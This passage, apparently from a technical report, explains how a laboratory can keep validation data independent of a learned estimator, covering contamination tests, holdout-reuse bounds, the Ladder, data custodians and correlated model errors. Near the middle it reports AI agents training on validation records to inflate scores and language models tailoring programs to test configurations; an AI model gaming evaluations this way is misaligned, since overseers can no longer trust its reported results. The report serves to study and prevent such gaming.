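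Some earlier tests had looked much better because of how researchers chose the test data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) discusses WikiMIA, which used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training records and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. Without using the model at all, one method correctly identified 94.7 per cent of the training records with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It did far better than any real membership test on the same data because the text itself shows roughly when it was written. Common methods did worse on splits without such clues.

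Even a test that good would be of limited use for single records. If 100 of the 2,000 validation records had leaked, it would flag about 95 of them and about 95 of the 1,900 clean ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a test with an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than random selection, would typically flag 5 leaked records and 95 clean ones.

A weak signal can become useful when the developer averages it over many records, a method called dataset inference. Suppose training on a record raises its familiarity score by 0.1 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.53. With 2,000 independent suspect records and 2,000 unseen ones for comparison, the difference would be about 3.2 standard errors. In the laboratory, familiarity scores from the same experiment may be as strongly correlated as log scores are. The 2,000 records would then be equivalent to 244 independent ones, and the difference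 would be only 1.1 standard errors. If only 100 of the suspect records had leaked, the difference would be undetectable with or without this correlation.

The comparison records must also come from the same distribution as the suspect records, or the test will detect some other difference between them. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies distribution shift and scale as the ways contamination detection fails.

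Order-based tests don't need comparison records. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) cites a well-known one from *Proving test set contamination in black-box language models*. A model trained on a file may give the order of its records a higher probability than other orders. The laboratory would shuffle its validation file once before anyone else could obtain it. Later, it would compute the model's log probability for that file and for 99 new shuffles. If the model had not been trained on the file, each of the 100 versions would be equally likely to score highest, so the laboratory's version would do so only 1 per cent of the time.

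That false-alarm rate is exact, which is rare among these tests, but it holds only if the original order was random. A model might assign a higher probability to a file sorted by date or dose even if it never trained on that file. The rate of missed leaks is probably high, because the signal disappears if the training program shuffled the records or if only a summary leaked. The test also requires the model's log probabilities, which providers of closed models do not always supply.

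*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes CoDeC, a newer probe that NVIDIA uses alongside its search of the training data. CoDeC measures how a model's confidence in a record changes when the prompt also contains other records from the same dataset. The added records usually help the model predict a record from an unfamiliar dataset, but they help less when the model was trained on that dataset, and can interfere with what it has memorised. Combining these changes over many records gives a score for the whole dataset.

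CoDeC's developers tested it on models with public training data and found that it separated training datasets from unseen ones better than three older methods. However, the unseen data postdated each model's training cutoff, so the two groups also differed in age, as in WikiMIA. This flaw is probably less serious for CoDeC, because it compares the model's confidence in the same record with and without examples. But if the laboratory's estimator was trained properly on 320 experiments, it has already learned the format and typical outcomes of such records, so examples may not raise its confidence even if the other 80 never leaked.

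None of these tests can show that a validation set is clean. Spiesberger and colleagues add that memorisation tests usually depend on matching strings and are unlikely to reveal semantic duplicates. A positive result from a well-designed test is still a good reason to stop using the set.

### Removing the training record or the validation record

When a search finds a match, the best remedy is to remove the training record and retrain. Deleting the record from the file doesn't change a network already trained on it, and further training on clean data may not erase the effect. If the laboratory saved a checkpoint from before the estimator was trained on the record, retraining can start there. Removing so little data rarely harms the model. *MultiSynt/MT* compared models trained with and without the flagged documents to confirm that removing them had no measurable effect on later performance.

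If retraining is too expensive, or the base model belongs to somebody else, the laboratory can drop the matching validation record instead. This can also make sense for very short records. *Hubble* removed training documents that matched its longer test texts. Most of its test questions were very short, and removing every match could have discarded too many documents, so it dropped those questions instead.

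Researchers can also remove the overlap from the test set and from the training data, and compare the results. For *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), they first rescored their models without the test items that shared a 13-gram with the training data. They then removed the 0.13 per cent of training rows that shared a 13-gram with any test and retrained a model with 1.34 billion parameters from scratch. The improvement under study remained in both cases. This is good evidence that copied text didn't cause it, but a 13-gram search could not exclude semantic duplicates.

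Dropping validation records that have duplicates introduces a bias, because they are not a random sample. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. In the laboratory, people may write more about standard doses, whose outcomes are also easier to predict. Suppose a clean estimator would average −0.2 nats on records with duplicates and −0.5 on the others. If 5 per cent of the records have duplicates, dropping them lowers the mean from −0.485 to −0.5, which hardly matters. If 40 per cent do, the mean falls from −0.38 to −0.5, and a good theory could fail because the remaining records are harder to predict. Dropping records can also favour a theory that is better at predicting outcomes at unusual doses.

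The laboratory can reduce this bias by giving more weight to the remaining records at standard doses, so that each dose counts as much as it did in the full set. This works if the dropped records resemble the remaining ones at the same dose. The laboratory should set the rule for dropping records before looking at the scores, and the rule should not depend on how well any theory predicted a record. If the match came from a report on a whole experiment, the laboratory should drop all 25 cultures, since the report may show that the incubator ran warm. When the 100 leaked records make up four complete experiments, dropping them raises the standard error only from 0.064 to 0.066 nats.

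## Limiting the use of the validation set and replacing it

A validation set that starts out free of overlap with the training set can still lose its independence through use. Suppose the laboratory checks a theory on its 80 reserved experiments and the theory fails. The staff adjust the threshold dose and check again, and the theory passes. No validation record has entered the estimator's training set, but the staff revised the theory in response to its score on those records. If the laboratory also retrains the estimator after a disappointing result, the estimator comes to depend on those records too.

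### Theories fixed in advance and theories chosen along the way

Checking many theories does little harm if the laboratory fixes the list beforehand. Suppose it writes down K theories before anyone opens the validation set, and scores each record on a scale from 0 to 1. There is then at least a 95 per cent chance that all K average scores lie within

√(log(40K) ÷ 2n)

of their true values, where n is the number of independent records. The 2,000 validation records are worth about 244 independent ones, so the margin is 0.087 for one theory and 0.147 for 1,000.

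The formula fails when earlier results influence later theories. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly it can fail with an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition, where contestants guess hidden yes-or-no labels and see their scores:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than chance.
3. Combine them by majority vote and submit the result.

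Each list in the vote was right slightly more than half the time by luck, and voting combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50 per cent in proportion to √(k/n). With 400 lists and 4,000 labels, it would be about 57 per cent, whereas the best single list would typically score about 52. On new labels, the combined list is right half the time. A theory generator that merges features of its best-scoring theories could do much the same thing without anyone intending an attack.

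Ordinary data analysis can inflate accuracy on held-out data too. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no method could predict new labels with more than 50 per cent accuracy. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 most strongly correlated. Its accuracy on the held-out records was over 63 per cent because the analyst had used those records to choose the attributes.

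### A budget of information

Limiting what earlier analyses reveal about the data limits the bias in later ones, a principle that Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, finds throughout research on this problem. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, express it as a bound on the average bias of the score that the analyst finally reports:

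bias ≤ √(2σ²I/n)

Here σ measures how widely the score of a single record can vary, and σ = 1/2 is enough for any score between 0 and 1. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of theory and the chance part of the scores. If the laboratory chooses the theory without looking at the validation set, both I and the bias are zero.

Picking the best of 1,000 equally good theories uses log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. With the earlier error of 0.1 nats per record in each theory's average score, the bound is 0.37 nats, close to the actual excess of 0.32. When one theory is clearly better than the rest, the winner is nearly the same whatever the noise, so the choice contains little information about the noise and I is lower. The bound is then looser unless it is calculated with this lower I.

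A pass/fail answer reveals at most log 2 = 0.69 nats. If the laboratory will tolerate a bias of b, the number of checks it can make is

k = n × b² ÷ (2σ² × log 2)

For scores between 0 and 1 and a tolerated bias of 0.1, this gives:

| Independent records | Information budget (nats) | Pass/fail checks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 244 | 4.9 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 57 |

The laboratory should use the middle row. The last row would apply if all 2,000 cultures were independent. The effective sample size of 244 is approximate because it assumes a correlation of 0.3 within experiments. A stricter calculation would treat each experiment as a single record, which would leave only two checks.

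These figures describe the worst case, in which every answer is as informative as possible and the next theory uses all of that information. If nine theories in ten fail regardless of earlier results, an answer reveals 0.33 nats on average, and the budget of 4.9 nats covers 15 checks. A numerical score with three decimal places can reveal up to 6.9 nats, more than the whole budget.

Log scores have no lower limit, so the laboratory must impose one before it can apply the bound. If it replaces every probability below 0.05 with 0.05, log scores range over 3 nats, and a bias of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale corresponds to 0.3 nats per record, several times the standard error of 0.064. For a tolerated bias of 0.1 nats, the bound allows no checks with 244 independent records and only six with 2,000.

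### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult held-out data many times. It works like a guard who speaks up only when the training data have misled the analyst. The developer sets a threshold T, an amount of noise and a budget B, and adds a little noise to T. For each question about an average score, the program then does the following:

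1. It calculates the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than the noisy threshold (with some fresh noise added for each question), it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus noise, deducts one from B and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

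The noise makes it hard to infer anything about individual records from the answers. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the held-out data. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a real connection with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The laboratory could use cross-fitted scores on the other 320 experiments as the training averages, because the method's guarantee holds for estimates from any source that doesn't use the held-out data. However, the guarantee requires far more data than the laboratory's 244 effective records. For 100 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 14 million independent records. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these theoretical settings for direct use, and their own simulation used much less noise. The laboratory would therefore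 have to test its settings in its own simulations, without a useful formal guarantee.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method for competitions, in which the main purpose is to keep track of the best entry. The Ladder handles each new theory in three steps:

1. Calculate its average score on the validation set.
2. If this beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step, and make it the new best.
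3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Small improvements, which are often luck, therefore reveal almost nothing. One version has no settings to choose and uses the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best earlier entry as the step, calculated record by record. The laboratory would have to calculate it from whole experiments, since 25 cultures from one incubator don't vary independently.

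Blum and Hardt tested this version against their own attack, using 4,000 labels. The published score stayed within the range expected from chance, while an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased. They also replayed 1,785 real entries from a competition on photo quality, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the method does not distort the ranking in such cases.

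The Ladder can reveal even less. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes a version in which the program reports only whether a new model beat the best one so far. With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible patterns of answers up to the seventh improvement, but the error margin depends on the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 independent records, the simplest form of the paper's 95 per cent bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With the laboratory's 244 records, the same formula gives 11 and 21 points.

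### How much reuse has hurt in practice

From these bounds, one would expect severe overfitting on popular benchmarks. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000-image test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points out. Other researchers later built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

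*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet. But the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that on CIFAR-10 the drop was smaller for more accurate models, even though newer models had had more time to adapt to the old test. This suggests that the new images were somewhat harder and that reusing the old test caused little of the drop. Bertran and colleagues also cite a study of over one hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

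Researchers have offered several explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that competing models make similar predictions, so testing a hundred of them gives far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score. Overfitting is also harder when there are many possible answers, but this wouldn't help a laboratory whose cultures have only two possible outcomes, living or dying.

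Evidence from 2026 is mostly reassuring as well. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five classification tasks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, then chose one by its validation score and one by its test score. Choosing by test score inflated the result measurably on every task. However, in 48 per cent of the CIFAR-10 runs the two choices had the same test accuracy, nearly always because they were the same model. Three of the tasks were each tested with eight kinds of model, and in 20 of these 24 cases the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, while rankings barely changed.

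Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is relatively benign if everyone does it and reports it. This is less reassuring for a theory check, because the laboratory wants to know whether a theory's score is high enough, and a stable ranking of inflated scores isn't sufficient for that. A newer theory may also have benefited from more rounds of feedback than the one it replaces, and Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons are unfair when only some models were tuned on the test set. Their search was also random, whereas a theory generator bases each new attempt on earlier results.

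Two other studies tested AI agents that do use earlier results. Bertran and colleagues let agents develop models on eight datasets, some for several hundred rounds, and found that validation scores stayed close to scores on data the agents never used. Agents that learned only whether each model was an improvement did as well as those that saw full scores. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) examined why earlier research agents had stopped improving or got worse during long searches. Agents that measured their own performance reached the 57th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and were at the 56th after 72. Agents scored by an outside program against a fixed, hidden set of labels rose from the 72nd to the 76th over the same period. Making the final choice with the same hidden set as the search or with an untouched one made little difference. Inconsistent measurement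 therefore caused most of the apparent overfitting, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

The results were very different when agents had the validation records themselves. Bertran and colleagues gave agents full access to the records and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". In several cases the validation set was small or deliberately noisy. The agents trained on the validation records, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was over 10 per cent better than the result on unseen data. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) also reports that language models searching for high-scoring programs adapt the programs to the particular test configurations, even when nobody has encouraged the models to cheat.

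A laboratory probably doesn't need to discard its validation set after exactly seven checks. But most of the reassuring results come from tests with thousands of independent records, not 244, and none involves a search for theories scored by a learned estimator. It would be sensible to rank theories on the other 320 experiments, where mistakes matter less, and to use the reserved 80 only for the few theories the laboratory is seriously considering.

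### Who holds the data and what they report

The difference between those experiments suggests that access to the validation outcomes matters more than the number of checks. The laboratory should give the outcomes to a custodian who works on neither the theories nor the estimator. The theory team submits a finished theory and a fixed version of the estimator. The custodian runs the check on a separate computer, logs it and returns only the kind of answer agreed beforehand. The log should include failed runs and error messages, since they can also reveal something about the data.

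Hambardzumyan and colleagues enforced similar rules with software. They gave agents 80 per cent of the labelled data for training and kept two hidden sets of 10 per cent each, one to guide the search and one to choose the final model. A program outside the agents' control did all the scoring, and the agents received only a score from the first hidden set.

The custodian should not return scores for single records, because these would disclose the outcomes. An average score can disclose them too. Suppose a theory assigns a survival probability of 0.5 to 1,999 cultures and 0.9 to the last one. The average log score is −0.6929 if that culture survived and −0.6940 if it died. Anyone who sees four decimal places can tell whether it survived, and could repeat this for every culture. A pass/fail answer, or the Ladder with a reasonably large step, prevents this.

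FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows why such arrangements should be explicit from the start. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems, owns them and has access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that an AI company was paying for the problems. In a statement on the forum page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentions a verbal agreement not to use the material in training.

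Outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement, so the holdout matters more. It was to contain 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This lets Epoch AI test any developer's model against solutions that no developer has. The protection is incomplete, because someone with the statements could pay experts to solve them or train a model on similar problems. In the laboratory, the custodian could likewise withhold the outcomes of the validation experiments but release the doses, which the developer needs to search the training data for close matches.

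Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A custodian should therefore have an independent reviewer check a secret validation set before its first use.

### When to replace the set

A refresh replaces the used validation set with new data. The laboratory should decide in advance what will trigger one, because otherwise it will be tempted to replace the set when a favourite theory fails and keep it when the theory passes.

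The simplest trigger for replacing the validation set is that the laboratory has used all its allotted checks. Collecting 80 new experiments takes eight months at ten a month, so the laboratory has to start well before the checks run out.

Discovering a leak is another reason to replace the validation set, and it also casts doubt on old results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* rescored four base models on 20 tests, counting as wrong every question that the model could recite along with its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base dropped from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while the other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it also misses leaked questions that the model cannot recite. If the laboratory cannot tell which experiments leaked, it should retire the whole set. Otherwise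 it can drop the leaked experiments and rescore every theory it has accepted.

The laboratory also needs new validation data when its conditions change, for example when it buys a new cell line. Even if the old set is still clean, it measures how well a theory predicts results for cells the laboratory no longer uses. One sign of such a change is that even a simple baseline, such as the average survival rate at each dose, predicts new experiments worse than old ones.

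Retired data are still valuable. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, demoting the old one to a validation set in the usual machine-learning sense, one used for tuning. The laboratory can do the same with the 80 retired experiments and later add them to the training set, enlarging it from 320 to 400. It should first mark the change in their provenance records.

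### A bridge between old and new results

Replacing the validation set makes scores from different periods hard to compare. Suppose an old theory scored −0.50 nats per record on the old set and a new theory scores −0.55 on the new one. The new theory may be worse, or the new experiments may be harder to predict. If the baseline scored −0.60 on the old set and −0.68 on the new one, the new theory beats the baseline by 0.13 nats per record, while the old theory beat it by 0.10.

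A bridge set allows a more direct comparison. This is a group of experiments that the laboratory holds out at the same time as the first validation set, keeps out of all training and never uses for ordinary checks. At each refresh, the custodian scores the accepted theories on the bridge set, the retired set and the new set. Here are two possible results for one theory:

| Average score (nats per record) | Retired set | Bridge set | New set |
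|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated use inflated the old score | −0.30 | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Conditions changed | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.66 |

The retired set and the bridge set come from the same period, so changed conditions cannot explain a gap between them. The bridge set must be large enough to make a gap detectable. With 20 experiments, the standard error of the difference between the two is about 0.14 nats, so only a gap of nearly 0.3 nats or more would be distinguishable from noise. The custodian should also report these results sparingly, because repeated use makes a bridge set less reliable, as it does any validation set.

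The laboratory should recheck every accepted theory on the new set, since later work may have built on one that passed by luck. If the custodian checks them all at once, before anyone revises a theory, the list is fixed in advance and the margin grows only a little. On the 0-to-1 scale, it would be 0.111 for ten theories, compared with 0.087 for one. If a theory fails, the laboratory should also review any later theories that relied on it.

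Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* keeps the description of the earlier 350-problem version online so readers can tell which version an old score refers to. Comparing scores across the two versions also requires running the same models on both.

### Testing on each batch before training on it

A laboratory that keeps running experiments can also use each new batch first as validation data and then as training data:

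1. Fix the theories and the estimator before the batch begins.
2. Run the experiments and score every theory on the results.
3. Record the scores.
4. Add the batch to the training set, retrain the estimator and revise the theories.

Every outcome is new when it is scored, and all the data soon enter training. A batch of ten experiments gives a standard error of about 0.18 nats, which is too large for most decisions. After eight batches, the combined standard error is 0.064, the same as for the reserved set of 80.

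The scores also have a Bayesian meaning. Many theories contain unknown constants, and the marginal likelihood of such a theory is the probability of all the data averaged over the constants' possible values, weighted by their prior probabilities. Its logarithm is the sum of the sequential log scores. The same formula applies to a theory without unknown constants, but here each prediction averages over the constants' possible values, weighted by their probabilities given the earlier records.

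For example, suppose a theory assumes only that every culture has the same chance of survival, p, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Two cultures survive and a third dies. The theory gives the first survival a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, and the death 1/4, with each probability based only on the outcomes before it. The product is 1/12, for a log score of −2.48 nats. Averaging p²(1 − p) over all values of p from 0 to 1 also gives 1/12. If the laboratory had instead fitted p = 2/3 to the three outcomes and scored the same outcomes, the score would have been −1.91 nats. It would have been 0.57 nats higher because each outcome helped predict itself.

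The equality is exact only if the theory updates its predictions by Bayes' rule, which a retrained neural network only approximates. The sum of the network's sequential scores is still the logarithm of a proper probability for the whole series, but it measures the theory and the estimator's training procedure together. Cultures in one experiment also share an incubator, so the estimator has to give a joint probability for all 25 outcomes. Adding 25 separate log scores would ignore the information each culture's outcome gives about the temperature of the others.

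A theory's score may only include batches that began after somebody wrote the theory down. If theory G dates from January and theory H from May, the fair comparison starts in May, so that G doesn't benefit from its earlier successes or H from the January to April data it was designed to fit. Choosing the highest-scoring theory after several batches still favours lucky theories, so the laboratory needs at least one more batch to measure its score without that bias.

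### The enlarged-dataset rule

The mid-2026 Scientist AI design partly fits this cycle because Bengio and colleagues allow outcomes observed after deployment to enter only "a future enlarged dataset" for a subsequent run. A developer can therefore score the current Predictor on new outcomes before training the next one on them. Nothing leaves the dataset between runs, so the developer has to keep a bridge set out of it from the first run.

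The design also forbids choosing between versions of the Predictor based on how their forecasts turned out after deployment. Using the new scores to reject a theory about cells seems compatible with this, as long as the scores don't also determine which version of the Predictor is kept. A Predictor that fails on new data is the difficult case, because repeatedly retraining and deploying it until one version passes would reintroduce the forbidden selection, even if each training run used a fixed dataset.

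### Predictions before the data are public: CASP

The safest validation data are those that only a small group has when the predictions are due. Structural biologists have run a test on such data every two years since 1994. The test, called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), measures how well computer methods predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

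The organisers ask experimental laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just determined or soon will, but have not published. Participants receive only the sequences and submit their predicted structures by a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, did so well that many biologists considered the problem largely solved for single proteins. The result was convincing partly because the test structures could not have been in AlphaFold 2's training data.

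This protects the check even if a participant uses a model with undisclosed training data. Many test proteins still have relatives with known structures, and a method can do well on them by adapting a known shape, so assessors classify targets by how closely they resemble known structures. The organisers also depend on other laboratories for suitable proteins. The difficulty varies from round to round, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

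After each round, the structures normally become public, and developers can train on them before the next round. The cell laboratory could copy the method on a small scale by collecting the theories' predictions before it starts an experiment. It would have to choose the doses without regard to which theory they favour, and withhold the outcomes from the theory team until the custodian had scored every prediction.

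## Testing the separation and finding the errors it leaves

Even if the laboratory keeps its 80 validation experiments away from both the estimator and the theory team, the estimator can still be wrong about them. Some of its errors don't come from particular training records, so they affect new records as much as old ones. A small network may blur any theory's sharp threshold. A base model trained on hundreds of papers about a protective protein may predict survival whenever a theory mentions that protein. If a simulator uses the wrong rate of warm incubators, an estimator trained on its output will reproduce the mistake.

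Such errors keep ρ above zero in the formula for the winner's excess, ρ × s × m(K). With the ρ of 0.3 used earlier, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good theories still scores 0.10 nats per record too high.

### Correct predictions credited to a wrong theory

An estimator that predicts cultures accurately can still give a bad theory too high a score. Suppose 80 per cent of cultures survive at some dose, while the protein theory implies 60 per cent, although nobody can do the calculation. An estimator trained on the laboratory's real experiments has learned the actual survival rate, so it returns 0.8 whatever the theory implies. On new records the theory then averages −0.50 nats, when the correct score is −0.59. Over 2,000 such records, this inflates the theory's total score by 183 nats. More data cannot expose the error, because the estimator's predictions match the real cultures even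 though they don't follow from the theory.

A direct check avoids the problem, because a theory that specifies a survival probability of 0.6 scores −0.59 regardless of what the estimator has learned. The laboratory should therefore ask for explicit probabilities wherever it can get them, even if they cover only a few doses.

The laboratory can also measure the estimator's errors on theories simple enough to calculate exactly. For the temperature theory with two incubator states, the exact value is 0.70. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) recommends comparing a network with a trusted conventional method where one exists, partly because the developer can then choose which observations to test. A hundred simple theories would give a useful sample of errors, but those errors would probably understate the errors on complicated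 theories, which are the ones that need an estimator.

### Different models, same mistakes

The laboratory could score its chosen theories with a second estimator, but this helps only if the two make different errors. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from language models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They compared every pair among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and every pair among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions on another. On the first leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had more options, it was 42 per cent, compared with an expected 13 per cent. Models from the same company or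 with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models can easily share more errors than random guessing would produce. But shared errors do the same harm whatever their cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because some of their wrong answers matched that model's.

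Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even stronger agreement among forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82.

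These figures overstate how similar the models' judgement is. If an event with a true probability of 0.3 happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction. The human forecasters on Metaculus had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models. If all of that error was unavoidable chance, it alone would give three models with independent judgement a correlation of roughly 0.5. The rest of the correlation comes from mistakes the models share.

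*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied language models as judges, which is closer to the estimator's job. The researchers made ten judges from five open models with two prompts each. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choice with a trusted label. Over 1,133 pairs, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula used earlier for cultures that share an incubator, ten such judges are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones.

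The strongest judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the label on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open one was only 0.07.

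Mistakes in the labels could explain some of this. If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent errors on 3 per cent of the pairs, the judges would seem to be right 92 per cent of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59. There is no evidence that so many labels were wrong, but when judges make few errors, even a small share of wrong labels can raise the correlation substantially. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, and it also lists errors in the answer key among the possible causes.

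A model's developer is therefore a poor guide to its independence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reached the same conclusion after an auditor from another model family shared just as many errors with the judge it replaced. Replacing the judge improved accuracy by 10 points when the two models' errors were least alike and by 3 points when they were most alike. The paper tested only six arrangements, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

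Separate training data do not guarantee that two models make independent errors. Researchers already knew this about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, one reward model guided the training and another, trained on a separate half of the preference data, measured the result. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pointed out that both models had the same pretraining data and so might share errors. They pretrained five copies of a small model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models of similar accuracy. When one of these picked the best of many answers, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy rated its pick higher than models from the other copies did.

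Pretraining reward models with different seeds did not remove all their shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score highly on five such models. About half of its answers were in list format, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data, and all five models gave the lists high scores.

### Preference leakage

The theory generator and the estimator may also share a base model. The Scientist AI overview allows an untrusted generator as long as a neutral estimator evaluates its arguments, but a shared base model could make the estimator less neutral.

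Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student. If GPT-4o gives its student 62 per cent of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 38 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the score is 24 per cent.

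| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| One derived from the other | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same series, different model | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

These figures are for one kind of student and for GPT and Gemini judges. The same student showed no leakage with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the judges, so the effect is common but does not occur with every judge.

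The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to recognise them succeeded 82 per cent of the time, so the answers contained traces of their origin. Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

In the laboratory, an estimator could favour theories written in the style of its own base model, even if no validation record has leaked. To reduce this bias, a model from another family could rewrite every theory in one standard format before scoring. The laboratory could also correct the scores for any bias measured on separate labelled examples. In the same study, a correction of this kind reduced another measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

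### When the simulator is wrong

Developers often test an estimator's calibration on simulated records. For example, they take the simulated cultures that the estimator gave a 70 per cent chance of survival and count how many survived. This can expose a badly trained network but not a wrong simulator, because the same simulator produced both the training and test records.

Suppose incubators run warm 35 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of the time in the simulator. If a culture's chance of survival is 0.3 in a warm incubator and 0.8 in a normal one, 70 per cent of the simulated cultures survive but only 62.5 per cent of the real ones. The estimator learns 0.70, and testing it on a million new runs of the same simulator would not reveal the error.

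An estimator that ignores the theory can also pass a calibration test. Suppose half the theories imply a survival probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. An estimator that returns 0.5 for all of them is perfectly calibrated on average but useless for choosing between theories. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* gives an equivalent example, in which a network that estimates posteriors passes by always returning the prior.

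Radev, Schmitt and colleagues (2023), in *JANA*, built a system close to an estimator-scored check, with a learned likelihood network that can score held-out records. They caution that training on simulations guarantees self-consistency only in the "small world" of the simulator, not correct likelihoods for real data. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) give an example from psychology, using a simulator of reaction times that left out the occasional slow response from a person whose mind had wandered. A neural network and a conventional method agreed on data that fitted the simulator but gave clearly different answers on data with these slow responses. The network gave no warning, and such results can look reasonable.

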